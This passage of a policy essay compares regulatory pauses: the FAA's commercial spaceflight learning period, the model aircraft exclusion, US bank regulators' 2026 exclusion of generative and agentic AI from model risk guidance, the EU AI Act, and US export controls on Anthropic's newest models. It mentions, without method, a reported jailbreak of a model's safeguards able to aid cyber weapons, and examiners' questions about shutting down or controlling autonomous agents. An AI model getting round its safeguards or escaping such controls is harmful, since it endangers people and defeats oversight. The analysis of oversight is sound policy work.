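Passengers fly on informed consent instead. The company must tell them in writing about the risks of launch and reentry and about the vehicle's safety record. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) explains that passengers and companies must also waive claims against each other. These waivers probably prevent many of the lawsuits that Thierer expects to reveal harms while regulators wait. Passengers may also not have enough information to judge the safety of their flight, according to two of the researchers who reviewed the ban for Congress, quoted in Inside Outer Space's *report flags safety of commercial space travel*.

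### Seven extensions

| When Congress acted | New end date | Reason or circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | October 1, 2015 | Companies had taken longer than expected to develop their vehicles |
| November 2015 | October 1, 2023 | The industry wanted time to develop voluntary standards |
| September 2023 | January 1, 2024 | Congress had not finished a longer FAA bill |
| December 2023 | March 9, 2024 | The FAA bill was still unfinished |
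| March 2024 | May 11, 2024 | The FAA bill was still unfinished |
| May 2024 | January 1, 2025 | The FAA bill passed with only a short extension |
| December 2024 | January 1, 2028 | Industry groups wanted more experience and more standards first |

The early extensions made sense. Congress had set the period in years, although it was waiting for companies to fly people into space. None did between 2004 and 2018, so the original eight years ended with very little to learn from. The trade publication SpaceNews attributes several of the extensions to this slow progress.

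Commercial spaceflights with people aboard had become more common by 2023. Companies made 15 from 2004 through 2020, under FAA licenses or permits, and another 27 by June 2024. The total reached 51 by May 2025, and no passenger had died.

That record is still weak evidence of how safe the vehicles are. One of the 36 suborbital flights ended in a fatal accident, a rate of 2.8%, but with so few flights the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 0.1% to about 14%. When NASA pays companies to carry its astronauts, it requires a design whose estimated risk of losing the crew is no more than 1 in 270. Confirming that figure from flights alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 800 flights in a row without a fatal accident. At roughly ten flights a year, the learning period would have to last about 80 years. To judge safety sooner, a regulator needs engineering data and reports of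 close calls.

The one fatal accident came on October 31, 2014, when Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke apart on a test flight, killing the copilot and badly injuring the pilot. It was the only event through May 2025 that met the exception's conditions for a safety rule, but the FAA did not write one. The National Transportation Safety Board, which led the investigation, made eight recommendations to the FAA but did not ask for new regulations. In 2015 Congress extended the ban by eight years. The victims were test crew, and the death of a paying customer might have led to a different response.

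### What the regulator learned

In 2015, Congress ordered an independent review of the industry's readiness for regulation, and the FAA hired RAND, a nonprofit research organization, to do it. RAND's *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations*, published in April 2023, recommended letting the ban expire that October and giving the FAA more resources. RAND did not find that the ban had helped the industry develop standards or prepare for regulation. It did not show that the ban had done harm either, and thought the industry might have ended up in the same state without it.

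RAND had trouble measuring whether the industry was ready for rules. In 2017 the FAA had listed indicators of readiness, such as the number of companies flying and whether they shared safety data, but it set no targets for them, in order to give Congress "maximum flexibility". The FAA concluded in 2019 that no part of the industry was ready for rules, but in 2023 it concluded that the country was "ready for the sunset of the moratorium". Its industry advisory committee doubted this and wanted to wait until flights were routine and frequent, which it said "could take decades".

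The companies had learned a great deal from their own flights but kept most of it to themselves. When RAND asked for their internal safety standards, they declined, citing trade secrets, security and legal concerns. The information they shared in committee meetings was not enough for a robust analysis. The FAA did have some information, since it licenses launches and Virgin Galactic had to stop flying for a time in 2021 during an investigation of a mishap. But the agency learned less in almost two decades than the name "learning period" suggests.

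Some arguments for extending the ban relied on problems that the ban may have helped to cause. Companies wanted more voluntary standards before any regulation, while the FAA thought the lack of regulation might be one reason there were so few standards. A SpaceX executive told the Senate in 2023 that the FAA was already "overwhelmed" by its licensing work. Some people RAND interviewed worried that the ban was keeping the agency from getting the staff and experience it would need.

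The companies' best argument was that early rules could restrict design. The same executive warned that such rules could "risk freezing the industry at an early stage", and the vehicles differ so much that detailed requirements could easily favor one approach over another. The FAA responded by planning rules that set a required level of safety and let each company decide how to reach it. Several people told RAND that basic matters such as fire suppression and emergency exits would be a reasonable place to start. The FAA's approach seems a fair compromise, though companies would still have to show the agency how they met the standard.

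### What the end date accomplished

The spaceflight ban comes close to a test of Romano's proposal for temporary laws. Spaceflight had the independent review and the votes that Romano wanted, but no pass-or-fail criteria. Congress also never had to vote on the ban by itself, because every extension was part of a larger law. The latest was in the annual defense bill, SpaceNews reported. An industry still has to win a vote to keep a temporary exclusion, but that is much easier when the vote is mostly about something else.

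The end date did produce useful work. The 2015 extension required several reports, and as the 2023 deadline approached, the FAA published a plan for regulation and set up a committee with the industry to advise on it. The FAA has posted the committee's advice on its website as the *Human Space Flight Occupant Safety Aerospace Rulemaking Committee (SpARC 460) Recommendation Report*. The December 2024 extension required no new reports, so Congress may know less when it next has to decide.

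The FAA had expected to publish a final rule in about 2028 if the ban ended on time. It now cannot propose one until January 1, 2028, so a final rule is unlikely before 2029. Members of Congress had already introduced bills in 2023 and 2024 to extend the ban to 2029 or 2031. Meanwhile, the FAA is working on other spaceflight rules. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*, describes proposals on aborting rocket flights and on reentry risks, and a broader licensing overhaul to follow in 2027.

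### Model aircraft and the arrival of drones

The FAA had asked model aircraft hobbyists to follow voluntary safety guidelines since 1981. In 2007 it announced that commercial drones were subject to mandatory rules, but it did not extend those rules to hobbyists. The 2012 act barred the FAA from issuing "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft" if the aircraft met five conditions. It had to weigh 55 pounds or less, and its owner had to fly it purely for recreation, follow a national hobby organization's safety guidelines, stay out of the way of aircraft with people on board, and notify any airport within five miles. The FAA could still act against anyone who endangered other aircraft.

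These conditions suited members of model airplane clubs, but people flying camera drones could meet them too. An exclusion for an old hobby thus covered a new product, much as the FDA's restraint over the simple laboratory tests of 1976 later covered genetic sequencing. Whether the FAA's rules applied depended on the flight's purpose, so a photographer flying a drone for pay had to follow them, but a hobbyist flying the same drone over the same field did not.

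As drones became popular, safety incidents increased. In December 2015 the FAA required owners of small drones, including hobbyists, to register, pay $5 and mark their aircraft with a number. John Taylor, a hobbyist near Washington, D.C., sued the agency and represented himself. The FAA argued that the law had always required owners to register aircraft and that it had simply decided to stop exempting hobbyists from enforcement. In *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017), Judge Brett Kavanaugh rejected this argument because the rule created new duties and penalties for people who had never had to deal with the agency. "Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler," he wrote, adding that Congress was free to repeal the ban.

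The FAA could still require registration for hobby aircraft that failed any of the five conditions. But a rule that covered only some hobbyists would have been very hard to enforce, because an official who sees a drone near an airport can't tell who owns it or whether the owner follows a club's guidelines.

Soon after the ruling, the law firm Katten pointed out that Congress could change the law through the FAA's periodic reauthorization, which it was already working on. Congress first acted through the defense bill of December 2017, in a clause that simply put the rejected registration rules back into effect. Rupprecht Law, the site of a lawyer involved in the litigation, quotes the clause.

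Taylor also challenged the FAA's main drone rule of 2016, which limited when and where people could fly and required pilots to have certificates. He argued that the agency had long accepted that it had no authority over recreational models. The FAA replied that it had only been using its discretion. The FDA made a similar claim about laboratory tests and lost, but the court in Taylor's case did not have to decide which account of the FAA's past restraint was right. *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Garland, 2018) upheld the rule because the 2012 act had given the FAA new power to set safety requirements for drones, including hobby aircraft that did not meet the five conditions.

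Congress repealed the ban in the FAA Reauthorization Act of October 2018, six years and eight months after enacting it. Hobbyists now have to register, pass a safety test, and get permission to fly in controlled airspace, such as the area around a busy airport. They still don't need the pilot's certificate that commercial operators do. The FAA then wrote a rule requiring most drones to broadcast their identity and location (remote identification), and began enforcing it in March 2024, more than five years after the repeal. Model aircraft clubs can get approval for fixed sites where members fly without broadcasting, which preserves an exception for much of the original hobby.

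### Why Congress acted on drones first

The clearest difference is who could get hurt. The spaceflight ban never limited the FAA's power to protect people on the ground, and the people on board have at least agreed to take a risk. A drone near a runway endangers airline passengers who haven't agreed to that risk. This is a good reason to treat the two activities differently, and it probably explains more of the outcome than any congressional inattention to spaceflight.

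Outsiders could also learn about close calls more easily with drones than with spacecraft. The evidence about drones came from people the hobbyists did not control, such as airline pilots, who have every reason to report a drone they see. The spaceflight law allows new rules after a close call, but the company has the best information about what happened inside its spacecraft and may have commercial reasons to keep it private.

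Security was another reason to regulate drones. In 2015 the FAA told hobbyists not to fly in the restricted zone around Washington without permission. The 2018 law that repealed the model aircraft exclusion also let the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security disable drones that threatened certain sites. Knowing whose drone it is helps officers decide whether it is dangerous, so agencies outside aviation had an interest in ending the exclusion. NASA, the main government customer for commercial spaceflight, had less need for an FAA rule because it could write its own safety requirements into its contracts.

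The growing number of drones seems to have helped end the model aircraft exclusion, although growth usually makes an exclusion harder to end. More drones meant more incidents, and the first new requirement cost each owner only $5, far less than the premarket review that e-cigarette makers faced. Human spaceflight is a much smaller activity, with three companies flying people in 2025, but those companies had far more at stake in the rules than any single hobbyist. The operators on the FAA's advisory committee unanimously called the learning period "crucial".

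A serious accident could change this quickly. The FAA has a legal duty to promote commercial spaceflight as well as to regulate it. Congress removed a similar duty toward airlines in 1996, after a high-profile crash. Many of the people RAND interviewed feared that a disaster in space would lead to hasty rules, and the industry has particular reason to worry about that. If a disaster happens before 2028, the FAA will have to respond without ever having proposed a general safety rule for the people on board.

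## How US bank regulators set generative and agentic AI aside in 2026

The spaceflight learning period postponed rules that did not exist yet, whereas American bank regulators in April 2026 were dealing with banks that had already spent 15 years checking their models by an established method. Much of the argument over generative and agentic AI has been about whether that method could ever work on a chatbot.

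### How banks checked models under the 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the OCC jointly issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), better known as SR 11-7. It defined a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to data to produce "quantitative estimates". According to a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies were responding to banks' growing use of models, which was partly due to new capital rules. They worried that a model might contain a mistake and that a bank might use a good model for something the model was not designed to do.

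If a bank has a model that estimates how likely small businesses are to default on their loans, reviewers start with its conceptual soundness, or whether its design makes sense. They might ask why the model relies so heavily on cash flow, or whether its data include a recession.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what later happened. If the model predicted that 2% of 10,000 borrowers would default, the bank should see about 200 defaults. If it sees 300, that is very unlikely to be bad luck, so either the model is wrong or the economy has changed. Ongoing monitoring looks for changes that could make a good model unsuitable, such as the bank starting to lend to restaurants when most of its data came from factories.

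Most of this work was the responsibility of people who had not built the model and had no stake in whether it passed. The agencies called it "effective challenge" and thought it depended on incentives, competence and influence. Influence matters because managers can easily ignore a critic without it.

Supervisors also expected banks to review each model at least once a year, keep a list of all their models, and validate models bought from vendors as well as their own. Supervisors considered validation especially valuable in good times, when people tend to underestimate risk. Independent reviewers should challenge figures like AIG's estimate that it had a 0.15% chance of ever making a payment on its swaps.

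### What the agencies changed in April 2026

The replacement (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve, Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC) is looser in almost every respect. Most of this comparison comes from Sullivan & Cromwell.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that produces quantitative estimates | Only complex methods, so simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules do not count |
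| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the guidance |
| Size of bank | No threshold, though the FDIC used $1 billion from 2017 | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | No set frequency |
| Board of directors | Approves policies every year, directly or through a delegate | No specific duties |
| Vendors' models | Validation, plus a contingency plan | An understanding of the model and monitoring of its results |
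| Banks that depart from the guidance | Formally free to do so, but the text referred to "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance |

The last row matters less than it seems to. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank regulator, worded the promise slightly differently. Its *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. The joint text omits "alone" but keeps supervisors' power to act against unsafe practices.

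The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI in a footnote. They did not ask for public comment before issuing the guidance, and they had not in 2011 either.

The regulators may have excluded these systems to reduce the burden on banks, as well as because the systems were new. In a press release that day, OCC (2026) described the whole revision as part of its efforts to "reduce unnecessary burden", and the exclusion does that too. But at least one bank lobby group had been happy to keep AI under the old framework. In October 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association wrote in CBA (2025) that the 2011 guidance was "an effective foundation" for managing models, even as banks adopted AI. It asked the agencies to clarify the guidance because it thought this would remove barriers to using AI.

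The footnote leaves generative AI to banks' ordinary risk management, so the general expectations for every bank still apply, as Sullivan & Cromwell stress. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, similarly argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools they can use.

They are right about the law, but general expectations leave a lot undecided. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that classed a chatbot as a model knew it had to have independent people validate the chatbot before relying on it and repeat the review every year. The footnote leaves these decisions to the bank, and an examiner who disagrees has to show that the result is unsafe. Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that bankers now have to work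 out how to handle agentic AI on their own.

### Most banks had already skipped the checks

The gap in oversight opened before the new guidance came out in April. Four days before its release, the trade publication Risk.net published *The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026), a report on how banks were handling generative AI. According to a later Risk.net article, *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, the publication had found that most banks classed Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot and similar tools as productivity software instead of models, which let them give the tools to employees without validating them.

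The banks had a reasonable argument for this. The 2011 guidance defined a model as a method whose output was "quantitative in nature", and Copilot mostly writes text. It would be strange to treat a program that drafts emails like one that calculates how much capital a bank needs. But a footnote in the same guidance called for "a rigorous control process" for methods too qualitative to count as models. The argument also gets weaker as employees use the tool for more important work. If a loan officer asks Copilot to rate an applicant from 1 to 10, the output is a number and it affects a decision.

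At least two large banks, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, took the stricter view and validated generative AI by default, including assistants such as Copilot. Big banks could therefore adopt these tools and still review them, though outsiders can't judge how good the reviews were because neither bank's results are public.

The exclusion therefore approved most banks' existing practice of skipping validation rather than causing it, much as the CFTC's 1993 exemption approved a swaps market that had grown up without it. Examiners can no longer argue, as they could before April, that a bank's Copilot is a model. The exclusion also probably weakened the position of people inside banks who favored validation, since they can't tell their colleagues that the guidance calls for it. There is no sign so far that Bank of America or Goldman Sachs has stopped validating.

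### Whether anyone can validate a foundation model

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model that companies build specific products on. The head of AI at a large global bank told Risk.net, "You cannot validate a foundation model." *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker, also calls traditional validation before deployment "nearly impossible" for such tools.

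Each of the three checks from 2011 is hard to apply to generative AI. Reviewers can't fully explain why a foundation model gives a particular answer, which makes it hard to judge whether its design is sound. Outcomes analysis compares predictions with outcomes, but employees use a chatbot for thousands of tasks, and it may answer the same question differently each time. Monitoring is difficult because vendors keep updating their models, so the version a bank tested may be replaced within two months.

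Krishan Kumar Sharma, who works on model risk at Citi, accepts much of this. But in a paper published in the *Journal of Operational Risk* three weeks before the exclusion, he proposed that banks formally class both the generative AI system and each application built on it as models, and validate them before deployment. Sharma told Risk.net that foundation models are hard to validate "in the traditional sense", and that he wants to identify risks such as hallucination (confidently stated falsehoods). He does not think validation is enough by itself, so he would also require a person to check the output, which he considers the most important control against hallucination, and have employees use prompts from an approved list.

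The two sides disagree less than it appears, because a bank can test how well a tool does a particular job without understanding the whole model. If a bank wants a chatbot to summarize customer complaints, reviewers could check its summaries of 500 real complaints and count the serious errors. If they find 10, the error rate in the sample is 2%, and the true rate is probably between 1% and 4%. The bank can decide whether that is good enough, compare it with its staff's error rate, and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. This would not validate the foundation model, and the result would not apply if employees used the chatbot to check sanctions lists.

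Agents are harder to test because their errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete only about 82% of 20-step tasks without a mistake, assuming that the errors are independent and nobody corrects them. An agent may also take a wrong action, such as sending a payment, before anyone sees the mistake. Good test results on single answers are therefore weak evidence that an agent can safely run unsupervised.

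The American Banker piece also makes a more practical argument for flexibility. Criminals can use AI to find weaknesses in a bank's software without validating anything, and a bank that must wait for a long review before using AI in its own defense may be less safe. This is probably the best reason not to apply the 2011 guidance mechanically. But the agencies had dealt with this problem in the April text, for the models it still covers. A bank with "an urgent business need" can use a model before validating it, as long as it limits the use or watches the model more closely.

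The same text addresses two of the other difficulties. When reviewers cannot easily evaluate a model's theory, the Federal Reserve suggests that they compare it with other models or use measures of how interpretable it is. It also says that the principles "remain applicable" even when vendors keep their code and data secret. The agencies could have applied this flexible version to generative AI and admitted that parts of it would work badly. But they had no ready answer for a product that can do almost any task and changes every few months.

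Neither side has published much evidence. Sharma says his recommendation comes from testing, but he withheld the results because they are confidential. The claim that validation is impossible seems to assume a very strict form of validation, which the agencies had just stopped asking for.

### Britain and Canada kept AI in

Other countries did not exclude the same technology. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied its statement on model risk, SS1/23, since May 2024. SS1/23 defines a model much as the American guidance did in 2011, except that the output may be qualitative. A program that writes text can therefore count as a model, so the argument American banks used for Copilot does not apply. When banks rate the complexity of models that use newer techniques, the British regulator suggests they consider how explainable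 the models are and whether they might be biased.

Canada's bank and insurance regulator went further in Guideline E-23, which names AI and machine learning in its definition of a model. It published the final version in September 2025 and gave institutions until May 2027 to prepare. This is a fairly generous way to regulate a new technology, because firms have time to adapt but know from the start that the rules will cover them.

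The comparison shows that the American agencies could have included generative and agentic AI, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to leave it out. British and Canadian banks still have to work out how to test a chatbot, and a regulator can include AI in a definition without knowing how to test it. The Canadian guideline has not taken effect. The British statement covers only banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, so it excludes many smaller banks. The consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (July 2026) describes the international approaches as increasingly divergent.

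### Examiners kept asking

American supervisors kept looking at generative AI. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in an April speech that regulators should assess whether their guidance was "fit for the future". By June, examiners were raising AI in every bank examination, according to people who spoke to Reuters. *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) summarizes the Reuters report. The OCC and the Federal Reserve wanted banks to list where they used AI in riskier work such as lending and sanctions checks. They asked whether a bank could shut a system down, whether the system could access data it wasn't meant to, and whether vendors' subcontractors met the bank's standards.

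The examiners relied on existing law and guidance for this, including guidance on model risk, which is a little awkward because the agencies had just excluded the newest tools from that guidance. But examiners can go into a bank and ask questions, so this exclusion kept much less information from regulators than the historical ones did. The FDA could not find out which laboratories' tests had a known flaw, and spacecraft companies refused to show RAND their internal safety standards.

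In September, the state regulators' umbrella group published a playbook for examiners that includes the generative systems federal guidance leaves out, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). The playbook contains questions to ask, documents to request and tiers of risk, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reports that by November the states were making AI part of routine supervision of banks and other financial firms.

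State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks by number, but most of the biggest banks have national charters and are supervised by the OCC. The playbook will therefore matter most for smaller banks. Many of these fall below the federal guidance's $30 billion threshold, so the guidance would have been of little use to them even if it had covered generative AI.

The same month, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatened the financial system. They wanted Congress to go in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had "spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance" (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). Fixing this problem through Congress would be slower than having the agencies rewrite their own guidance, which they can do at any time.

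In October, Reuters reported that three top federal regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI models (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). Their questions had changed since June, and they now wanted to know whether banks used Chinese technology, used AI agents to defend against hackers, and could control increasingly autonomous systems. European supervisors were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from an attack. An executive at a large European bank was worried about major damage to banks and markets within six months.

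These reports depend on anonymous sources, and nobody outside the agencies knows what happens when a bank gives a bad answer. Examiners normally criticize a weakness formally and escalate if the bank does not fix it. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked the federal regulators to scrap recent policies that make both steps harder, because the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

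Her objection was to different policies, but it is also relevant to the exclusion. Because the guidance leaves out generative AI, supervisors have to rely on their general powers. If the agencies have also raised the threshold for using those powers, examiners are in a weaker position than under the 2011 guidance, when they could point to a specific text and faced fewer obstacles to criticizing a bank.

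### The OCC's framework for examiners

On November 4, six and a half months after the exclusion, the OCC published its supervisory framework and announced it in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, because the April guidance already covers other kinds. It has sixteen components, including data governance, privacy, cybersecurity, testing, vendors and internal audit. The OCC groups them under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance.

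The OCC suggests ranking a system's risk by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank gives it, and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how sophisticated it is. For example, it says a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only helps employees draft internal documents.

This distinction is better than the agencies' April division of AI by type. The April guidance would cover neither system in the OCC's example, so it wouldn't help a bank decide which one to worry about, while the framework directs examiners to the agent that can move money.

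Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to freeze accounts that show signs of fraud. An examiner using the framework could start by asking what the agent is allowed to do, which data it can access and who can suspend it. The examiner might then ask how quickly the bank can reverse a wrongful freeze, since the customer may be unable to pay rent in the meantime.

The examiner could then ask about human control. The framework distinguishes between a human in the loop, who approves each freeze before it happens, and a human on the loop, who watches the agent and can step in. If the agent freezes 2,000 accounts a day and each approval takes one minute, approving every freeze would take more than 33 hours of work a day. The bank would need at least four or five people doing nothing else, and they would probably start approving freezes without much thought. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC lets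 the choice depend on the consequences, the agent's autonomy, whether the action is reversible and the number of actions.

The agency disclosed that it had used AI to help prepare the framework and that a human had reviewed, edited and approved it.

Under the framework's cautious wording, a bank "may" assess each use before deployment, and its controls "could" get stricter as the consequences grow. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and it does not require banks to set a separate limit on the AI risk they will accept or to add up their AI risk across the whole bank. The document is not enforceable, but Morrison Foerster point out that banks can learn from it what examiners may ask.

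There are good reasons for some of this restraint. An AI system that makes bad loans creates credit risk, which banks already know how to manage, and a separate AI department could have less influence than the people who run lending. But the framework adds no new duty to report failures to the OCC, so examiners will mostly learn about problems one bank at a time. That is a weakness if many banks depend on the same few AI companies, because a fault in one company's model could affect all of them at once. Supervisors seem to be aware of this, since they were already asking about dependence on outside technology providers in October.

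### Whether this counts as a return

The framework partly restores oversight by giving the OCC's examiners a written, public basis for assessing generative and agentic AI at national banks. The OCC produced it in months, whereas derivatives took 12 years to go from the first warning to a law. The OCC could move quickly because the exclusion was only guidance, which it could change without Congress or a formal rule, and because it had no doubt about its authority over banks. It could withdraw the framework just as quickly for the same reasons.

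The April guidance is not enforceable either, so lack of enforceability is a weaker objection to the framework than it sounds. If the agencies had included generative AI in April, banks would have gained a description of "sound practice" but no binding rules. The more important differences are that the framework is for examiners rather than banks, and that only the OCC issued it, whereas three agencies issued the April guidance. Bowman had questioned the existing guidance in April, but the Federal Reserve seems to have acted since then mainly by asking questions in examinations. There is even less on the public record about the FDIC.

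The exclusion also remains in force and still has no end date. Even if regulators lifted it completely, the restored oversight would cover only how banks use AI, since separate rules apply to the companies that develop the models.

On July 9, CRA described the agencies' promised request for information as still planned, and the agencies do not appear to have published it by early December. They issued a similar request in 2021, the FDIC's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Banks answered it before ChatGPT existed, so their answers are of little use for deciding how to supervise the products the agencies have now excluded.

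Experienced model risk managers, including Sharma, expect separate guidance on generative and agentic AI eventually. Risk.net's article notes that for the 2011 guidance, supervisors waited for banks to develop good practices and then adopted them. The same approach could work again, but the result would depend heavily on which banks supervisors copied. In early 2026, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs were validating these tools by default, and most of their competitors were not.

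## Where other rules include or omit frontier AI

By late 2026, the European Union had added frontier models to a law whose first draft did not cover them. The United States still had no federal statute written for these models, so the government used one meant for exports. A few states had passed their own laws, and members of Congress wanted to override those laws.

### How the EU brought general-purpose models in

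The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI systems according to their intended purpose. A program for screening job applicants would have to meet strict requirements, while a spam filter would face almost none. The draft had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do both tasks.

The EU nearly wrote an exclusion for general-purpose systems into its AI Act. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the talks between national governments, circulated a draft under which putting such a system on the market would not by itself bring it under the act. In December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, the governments agreed that some of the act's strict requirements should eventually apply to general-purpose systems. They had settled most of that text before the release. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for separate duties on developers of foundation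 models.

France, Germany and Italy objected in November 2023, when the negotiations were almost over. They argued in a joint paper that the risks come from how people use AI rather than from the models. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both promising AI companies, were lobbying against strict rules.

Their argument has some merit, since a model that is harmless when it writes poems can keep someone from getting a job when an employer uses it to reject applicants. But thousands of companies may build products on one model, and they usually can't inspect its training or repair a flaw inside it. A rule that covered only those companies would give them duties they could not carry out. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on binding duties for model developers.

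The final act has two levels of duties. Developers of general-purpose models must generally document them, give information to companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A common rule of thumb for estimating this total is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) and by the number of word fragments in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion word fragments takes about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the parameters would put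 the model over the threshold, at about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

If a better training method later halves the computation needed for the same abilities, the larger model's successor falls back under the threshold. The Commission can then designate that model individually or change the threshold, and neither requires a new law.

### Delays for older AI, enforcement for the newest

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

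Meanwhile the EU postponed other parts of the AI Act. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, and they took effect on July 27, 2026. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring will now apply from December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products will apply from August 2028.

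Because of the delay, in late 2026 the EU could enforce its rules on the newest general-purpose models but not yet its rules on credit-scoring software. The American bank guidance did nearly the opposite, covering many credit-scoring models and leaving out generative AI. The EU probably made this choice more because technical standards for high-risk systems were unfinished than because it judged one technology more dangerous. The choice still shows that legislators can delay AI rules without giving the most powerful models the longest delay.

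Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order changes. The Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The office had little staff for this work, with 36 people in its evaluation unit just before the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

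### A voluntary framework with a secret threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order states that it gives no power to create mandatory licensing.

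The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would presumably not be covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of further gaps if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short to find the risks.

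Officials finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, lists which models the framework covers as one of the things outsiders don't know. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, has sued for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). There may be good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret, since they could show attackers what to aim for, but those reasons don't apply to the procedure, such as how long a review lasts or who makes the final decision.

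In one publicly known exclusion, the administration left open models, which anyone can download and run, outside the framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who thinks the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for the leading Chinese open models. That is probably true, because a Chinese company has little reason to volunteer for an American security review. But the exclusion also covers American open models, whose developers could take part, and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

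### Eighteen days of export controls

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department also used compulsion. On the evening of June 12, it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use the company's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The letter covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and no way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

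The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

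The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter, a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against exports that foreign military intelligence services might use. Neither had ever supported a worldwide ban on access to a computer service. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought Commerce lacked that power.

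*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, compares the models with ordinary software. Giving a foreign worker in the United States the source code of a controlled program counts as an export, but giving the same worker a copy that only runs does not. Someone who types a question into Fable doesn't even get a copy, since the model stays on Anthropic's computers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and suggests that some of the model's answers could be controlled "technology" if they contained information needed for a cyberattack. That argument would support controlling dangerous answers better than it would support banning all access.

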